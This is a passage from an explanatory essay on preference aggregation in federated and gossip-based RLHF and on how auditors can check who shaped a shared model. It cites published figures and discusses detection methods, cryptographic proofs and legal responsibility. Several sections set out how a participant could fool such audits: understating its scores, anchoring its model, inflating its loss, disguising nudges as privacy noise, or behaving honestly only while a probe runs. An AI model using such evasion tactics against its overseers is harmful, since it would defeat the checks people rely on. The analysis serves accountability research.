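If everyone must share a model, a server can at least give more weight to the groups the model serves worst. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared four ways to combine groups' scores, using a 2-billion-parameter model. Each group was a country in an international opinion survey. The server sent out the model's answers, each group scored how well they matched its own opinions, and the server combined the scores into one reward. It used the average, the lowest score, the highest score, or an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with low past scores.

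In one of their tests, the model ranked the possible answers to survey questions, and groups gave credit for each answer in the right position, with more credit for the top positions. A perfect ranking scores 1:

| Rule | Average over groups | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Lowest score | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Highest score | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule did best on average but slightly worse than plain averaging for the worst-served group, which it is meant to help. Srewa and colleagues write that it did best for that group, but the figures they quote are averages over all groups. The worst-served group did at least as well when the model was rewarded only for pleasing the happiest group as it did under the adaptive rule. The countries' preferences may not have conflicted enough for the rules to produce different results, and Srewa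 and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may be an easy case.

*APPA*, a later version of the method by the same researchers, has stronger results. These are its scores for the worst-served group on the ranking task, with countries or American demographic groups as the participants:

| Model and groups | Untrained | Average | Lowest score | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, countries | 0.434 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
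| Llama, countries | 0.351 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Qwen, countries | 0.277 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| Gemma, US groups | 0.255 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| Llama, US groups | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| Qwen, US groups | 0.218 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The 28% improvement mentioned earlier comes from the first row, where training on the average reward left the worst-served group worse off than no training at all. APPA's score there is only 6% above the untrained model's. For the American groups, APPA improved on averaging by 2% to 10%, and optimising for the lowest score did better than APPA in two cases out of three. Adaptive weights therefore seem to help, but not reliably more than this much simpler rule.

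They also give groups an incentive to understate their scores. A group whose past scores are 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight. If a country subtracts 0.1 from every score it reports, its reported preferences between answers stay the same, but its weight relative to the others becomes about 2.7 times as large.

Neither study tests whether anybody holds the resulting values. The target for each country is a predicted distribution of its people's answers, such as 60% for one option and 40% for another. A model could match Germany's distribution perfectly and still combine answers to different questions in a way that no German does.

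## Can the result be audited?

Suppose a network announces a shared model that refuses 40% of risky requests, and a hospital wants to check it before using it. An audit has to answer three questions:

- Influence: whose values shaped the result, and how much did each participant's count?
- Compliance: did everyone follow the agreed rules for mixing and training?
- Behaviour: does the model act as the network claims?

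Behaviour is the easiest to check, because an auditor needs only the finished model. The auditor can send it a sample of risky requests and count the refusals. The auditor would need about 1,100 requests to distinguish a refusal rate of 0.4 from the 0.371 that Ana, Ben and Chen reach under equal averaging. The sample also has to resemble what users will ask, and it may miss behaviour that appears only in rare cases.

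Passing this test doesn't show how much each participant influenced the result. A refusal rate of 0.4 may be the mean of three people's values, or the value of one participant who wanted 0.4 from the start and ignored the others.

### What the finished model leaves open

Even knowing the starting values isn't enough to show how much influence each person had on the result. Ana's 0.1, Ben's 0.2 and Chen's 0.9 average 0.4 if each counts for a third. They also give 0.4 if Ben has 5/7 of the influence, Chen has 2/7 and Ana has none, or if Ana has 5/8, Chen has 3/8 and Ben has none.

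Models with more numbers narrow this down. Suppose the three also start with values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 for how often an assistant should add warnings, and the final model is at 0.4 for refusals and 0.3 for warnings. The influence weights now have to satisfy three equations:

$$\begin{aligned} 0.1\,c_A + 0.2\,c_B + 0.9\,c_C &= 0.4 \\ 0.5\,c_A + 0.1\,c_B + 0.3\,c_C &= 0.3 \\ c_A + c_B + c_C &= 1 \end{aligned}$$

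Equal thirds are the only solution. In general, calculating the influence of $n$ participants requires at least $n-1$ numbers per model, and the starting models must differ in enough directions. Real models have far more parameters than a network has participants, so in pure averaging the starting models and the final one are normally enough to calculate everyone's influence. But the final model doesn't contain the starting models, so this is possible only if somebody kept them.

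### What logs add

A log of every model that participants send also lets an auditor check compliance. In pure averaging, Ben's new model is a weighted average of the models available to him, so the auditor can solve for the weights he used, which are his row of the mixing matrix. If the models have many parameters, one round of the log is generally enough to do this.

Working out the weights takes more rounds when each model has only one number. Ben moves from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first round and stays at 0.4 in the second, which starts with Ana at 0.133 and Chen at 0.667. Only weights of one third each fit both rounds.

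The early rounds matter most to an auditor because the models later become too similar to tell apart. After 20 rounds with Metropolis weights, Ana's and Chen's models differ by only 0.00024, which is about the smallest difference that a standard 16-bit number near 0.4 can record. *Active Sensing of Social Networks* (Wai, Scaglione and Leshem, 2016) points out that once a group agrees, its members' opinions no longer contain any information about the structure of the network. Records from only the last few rounds are therefore probably too late to be useful for an audit.

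### What participants can work out for themselves

A gossip network may have no central log, but participants can deduce a lot from their neighbours' messages. Suppose Ana starts at 0.1 and never communicates with Chen. Ben sends her his starting value, 0.2, and then 0.4. If she knows that Ben got 0.4 by averaging his, Ana's and Chen's starting values equally, she can work out that the three add up to 1.2, so Chen's is 0.9.

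This works only if Ben is honest. If he sends 0.3 in the second message, Ana will conclude that Chen started at 0.6, and she can't check this by another route. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* presents a theorem by Sundaram and Hadjicostis on when such deductions are safe. The theorem assumes that up to $f$ participants may add false amounts to their models in any round but send the same model to all their neighbours. A participant can then recover everyone's starting values if and only if it has at least $2f+1$ separate paths to every participant who isn't its neighbour. With two paths, one liar can produce two conflicting reports, and a third path breaks the tie. Recovery takes at most as many rounds as the network has members, and it works with almost any choice of weights.

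In the survey's example, one of six participants adds false amounts in two rounds. A participant with enough paths can identify the culprit, both false amounts and all six starting values. Another participant has only two paths to one of the others, and would have received the same messages if a different participant had lied and the starting values had been different.

Noticing that something is wrong takes fewer links than finding out who did it. *Consensus Computation in Unreliable Networks* (Pasqualetti, Bicchi and Bullo, 2010) measures a network by its connectivity $k$, the smallest number of participants whose removal would split it. For almost all weights, everyone can detect up to $k-1$ misbehaving participants. If the culprits know the network and work together, the others can be sure of identifying only up to half of $k-1$, rounded down. If the errors are random faults, the others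 can generally identify up to $k-1$. On a ring, $k$ is 2, so participants can detect a single liar but may not be able to tell who it is. On the line with Ana, Ben and Chen, $k$ is 1, so they have no guarantee of either.

According to the survey, these methods also require each participant to know the whole network and do a large amount of computation to find the culprits. With 100 participants and five culprits, there are about 75 million possible groups of five to consider.

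*Trustworthy Distributed Average Consensus based on Locally Assessed Trust Evaluations* (Hadjicostis and Domínguez-García, 2023) avoids this search by giving participants outside information about which neighbours to trust. Participants ignore messages from untrusted neighbours and correct their calculations when an assessment changes. If the assessments eventually become accurate, the group converges to the mean of its trustworthy members' values. The audit then depends on whoever supplies the assessments.

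None of these methods can detect a participant who starts from a false value and then follows every rule. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that such a lie shifts the result by a fixed amount, the size of the lie multiplied by the liar's influence weight. Chen could start at 1 instead of 0.9 and raise the group's result from 0.4 to 0.433. To raise it to 0.9, he would have to start at 2.4, and a check that values lie between 0 and 1 would expose him. If he could ignore the mixing rule, he would bring everyone to 0.9 by keeping his own value there. So enforcing the rule is useful even though nobody can verify the starting values.

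### Probing a network with planted participants

An auditor who has no record of the early rounds can still learn who listens to whom. Wai and colleagues propose using stubborn participants, whose values the auditor chooses and holds fixed. The auditor lets everyone else settle, repeats this with different fixed values, and uses the results to work out how much weight participants give one another. For example, if Ana is fixed at 0 and Chen at 1, and Ben settles at 0.5, he gives them equal weight. If he settles at 0.8, he gives Chen four times as much weight as Ana.

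The probe can't measure how much weight Ben gives his own model, because that weight affects only how quickly he settles. Wai and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable when the auditor sees only resting values.

The number of planted participants is a bigger obstacle. In simulations with 60 ordinary participants, planting about 20 stubborn ones was enough when the auditor already knew which links existed. Without that knowledge, it took at least 33 to recover the weights almost exactly. Networks with a few highly connected hubs were harder to reconstruct than networks where everyone had about the same number of links. Wai and colleagues suggest that a few stubborn participants could replace many by moving around the network.

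In gossip learning, the planted models would also shift the participants' models towards the planted values, so the auditor would have to run the probe separately from the real training. A participant who recognised the probe could follow the rules until it ended.

### Why local training hides deviations

Most of these methods assume pure averaging. Pasqualetti and colleagues call a participant misbehaving if it ever adds anything to the prescribed weighted average. By this definition, every participant that trains on its own preference pairs between rounds is misbehaving.

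An auditor with a complete log can still subtract the agreed average from the model Chen sent. The remainder should be his training step, but the auditor can't confirm that without his data. Suppose Ana and Ben train with $\eta a = 0.1$ while Chen never moves from 0.9. Ana's and Ben's models then settle at 0.517 and 0.642, as in the earlier section on stubborn participants. All three models would settle at the same values if Chen followed every rule, sincerely wanted 0.986, and had a loss ten times as steep because he summed it over ten times as many preference pairs.

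An auditor has a better chance before the models settle. With fixed data and plain gradient steps, the same model always produces the same training step, so if Chen's model stays at 0.9, his step should stay the same too. But for a stubborn Chen to remain at 0.9 while Ben's model approaches his, his supposed step would have to shrink from 0.233 in the first round to 0.086 at the end. This would look suspicious, but he could say that he trains on a different random batch each round, keeps collecting new pairs, or uses AdamW rather than plain gradient steps.

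An auditor can still use probing to measure how firmly a participant is anchored. Suppose the auditor fixes Ana's and Chen's models, then raises both by 0.1. Ben's resting value rises by 0.1 if he only averages, but by 0.087 if he also trains with $\eta a = 0.1$. The smaller rise shows that something limits how far Ben's model follows the others, but not whether that something is sincere data.

### Influence when training continues

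An auditor who knows the mixing matrix, the learning step and the curvature of everyone's loss can use the resting-point formula to compute exact shares of influence. The table shows the makeup of Ana's final model in three cases. Ana's and Ben's mixing weights don't change between cases, and $\eta a$ is 0.1 for both.

| What Chen does | Ana's value | Ben's value | Chen's value | Ana's final model |
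|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and mixes as agreed | 0.464 | 0.303 | 0.233 | 0.317 |
| Mixes as agreed but triples his loss | 0.407 | 0.230 | 0.363 | 0.413 |
| Never moves | 0.347 | 0.151 | 0.503 | 0.517 |

A share of 0.233 means that if Chen's preferences had led him to 0.8 instead of 0.9, Ana's model would have settled 0.023 lower. In the first case, each person's value has a weight of exactly one third in the average of the three final models, even though Ana's value has nearly half the weight in her model. An auditor who inspected only the agreed mixing matrix would calculate the first row in every case.

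The shares also assume squared-distance losses. For a neural network trained with DPO, the curvature changes as the model moves, so no single table of shares applies to the whole run. When language models exchange arguments instead of parameters, some of the influence may come from hidden anchors left by their developers' training, and an audit that divided influence only among the participants would miss this.

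### Tracing the effect of data

Another approach follows the effect of particular data through the network. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, define the influence of a batch of training data as the difference it makes to the loss on a chosen test example, both in the participant's own model and in models further away. Measuring this directly would require repeating the training without the batch. They estimate it from gradients instead. For data $z$ that participant $j$ uses and a test example $z'$, the effect on a neighbour $k$ is approximately

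$$-\eta\, q_k W_{kj}\, \nabla L(\theta_j; z)^{\top}\, \nabla L(\theta_k; z')$$

where $q_k$ is the importance that the group assigns to participant $k$. If the two gradients point the same way, the number is negative, which means that training on $z$ lowers the neighbour's loss on $z'$. For participants further away, the estimate multiplies the weights along the path and corrects for the curvature of the losses in between. In this version of gossip, participants train before they mix. If Chen's training moves his model up by 0.01, Ben's moves by a third of that. Ben's own training then removes a tenth of the effect when $\eta a = 0.1$, and Ana receives a third of what is left, or 0.001.

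Zhu and colleagues tested the estimate in networks of 32 participants that learned to classify images. The estimate closely matched the measured effect on direct neighbours. In another test, one neighbour had trained on randomly mislabelled images, and its score usually stood out from those of honest neighbours.

The method has three weaknesses for auditing preferences. Its estimates shrink quickly with distance, but small effects keep circulating and add up. In the first row of the table above, the effect that reaches Ana by the shortest path accounts for only about a twentieth of Chen's 23% share. The scores also depend on who chooses the test examples. If Ana supplies them, Chen's honest preferences will probably look harmful, for the same reason that filters misclassify dissent as an attack. Finally, the calculation needs participants' gradients, and a dishonest participant could report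 false ones.

### Signed logs and proofs of training

Cryptography can make records harder to falsify. Participants can sign every model they send, along with its fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. If Chen sends different models to two neighbours, they can compare fingerprints and prove it, and he can't deny what he sent. The theorem about recovering starting values assumes that everyone sends the same model to all their neighbours, and these checks enforce that assumption.

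Fingerprints take up little storage, but an auditor who wants to recalculate the averages also needs the models. At 670 megabytes per adapter, the figure from Jiang and colleagues, a run with five participants and 50 rounds would produce a manageable amount of data, about 170 gigabytes, but the same run with 1,000 participants would produce about 34 terabytes.

Signatures prove who sent a model, but not how the sender computed it. With a zero-knowledge proof, the sender can show that they performed a specified calculation correctly without revealing the private data behind it. The sender first commits to the data, so that it can't be changed later, and then proves that the training step used it. Proofs are fast to check but slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives a proving time of two to four minutes on a data-centre processor for one step of low-rank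 fine-tuning on a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

Jiang and colleagues tested decentralized DPO over 50 rounds of eight training steps, or 400 steps per participant. At these speeds, each participant would train for a minute or two and then spend 14 to 28 hours producing proofs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports faster times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the size of the adapter, which would reduce the proving time to between two and three and a half hours. A laptop needs only 132 milliseconds to check a combined proof of 10,000 steps. DPO would probably require more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, because it evaluates two answers under two models. Even so, a day of computing would be practical for a hospital that updates its assistant every few months.

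Proving how a model performs takes less computation than proving how it was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed model achieves a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation required doesn't grow with the number of training steps, and Xia and colleagues list about two minutes for the operations it covers in a 13-billion-parameter model. This helps with the behaviour question when participants don't want to hand over their models. It doesn't help with the influence question, because a model imposed by one stubborn participant can achieve the same score.

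Xia and colleagues also describe alternatives that avoid most of the overhead. Trusted hardware runs the training quickly inside a protected part of a chip, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer. Several parties can repeat the same calculation and resolve any disagreement, which works if at least one of them is honest. An auditor can also rerun parts of the training from saved checkpoints, which gives statistical evidence but no cryptographic guarantee. But rerunning someone's training normally requires their preference pairs, which gossip was supposed to keep local.

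### The conflict with privacy

The methods that help an auditor also help curious neighbours infer private information. Ana needed only two messages from Ben to work out Chen's starting value. Zhu and colleagues note that participants can reconstruct their neighbours' gradients from shared parameters, and gradients can reveal information about the data used to compute them.

The usual defence is to limit the size of each gradient and add random noise to it, but the noise also hides cheating. In Jiang and colleagues' formula, a fairly common privacy setting ($\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$) adds noise to each number in the gradient with a standard deviation about 4.8 times the maximum length of the whole gradient. A participant could nudge the model a little in every round and claim that the nudges were noise.

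Proofs can reduce this conflict by letting a participant show that it added the right kind of noise without revealing the original gradient. Xia and colleagues list a system that does this in 0.3 to 8.5 seconds per training example, but only for models of up to 11 million parameters, which is far smaller than a useful language model.

### What no proof can establish

Even a perfect proof begins with the preference pairs a participant chose to commit to. In the earlier Borda example, Ana got her favourite assistant chosen by falsely ranking its closest rival last. She could commit to those false answers, train on them as agreed, and prove every step.

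Some precautions make lying harder. If participants commit to their pairs before the first round, they can't adjust their answers after seeing which way the group is moving. Doctors could sign their judgements, so a hospital can't invent annotators. But a signature shows only that a doctor marked an answer, and the doctor may have been careless, under pressure from an employer, or trying to influence the outcome.

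Proofs can still limit the effect of a lie. DPO's bounded gradient gives each participant roughly one vote, provided that everyone uses the same learning step, averages the loss over their pairs and mixes as agreed. Without an audit, Chen can get more than one vote by keeping his model fixed or by tripling his loss. If he has to prove that he computed each update as agreed, he can still misstate his preferences, but he can't give them extra weight.

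### Who is responsible?

Suppose an audit finds that the shared model gives dangerous advice. In a federated system, the organisation that runs the server can exclude a participant, keep records and answer for the outcome. Jiang and colleagues raise the objection that gossip removes this organisation, so there may be nobody to ensure safety, remove malicious participants or provide an audit trail. They give three replies:

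- Participants need not be anonymous, since a group can admit only credentialed institutions.
- Append-only logs and zero-knowledge proofs can reconstruct where a model came from.
- A small group of auditing participants can provide accountability while keeping most of the benefits of decentralization.

The first reply is the most convincing, because hospitals and law firms already have legal identities and insurance. The second helps establish what happened but doesn't compensate an injured patient. The third is partly a concession, since the auditors would regain some of the power that gossip was meant to spread. Jiang and colleagues accept this and describe "accountable near-decentralized systems" as the practical target. They leave open how to audit contributions for quality and consent, and what recourse communities have if the shared model harms them.

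They also argue that the European Union's AI Act requires an identifiable deployer, which a network of anonymous participants may not have. The law firm Cooley explains that the Act applies to providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems. A hospital that uses a gossip-trained assistant would probably count as a deployer, and it is easy to identify even if nobody runs the network. The provider is harder to identify when 50 hospitals have jointly produced a model and each has a slightly different copy. The hospitals could name one member as the provider, but a private agreement may not settle who is legally responsible.

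Many of the obligations are not yet in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the enforcement of key obligations. The rules for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and the Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. But the transparency obligations in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt, so a network that launches an assistant today should already know which of its members will meet them.
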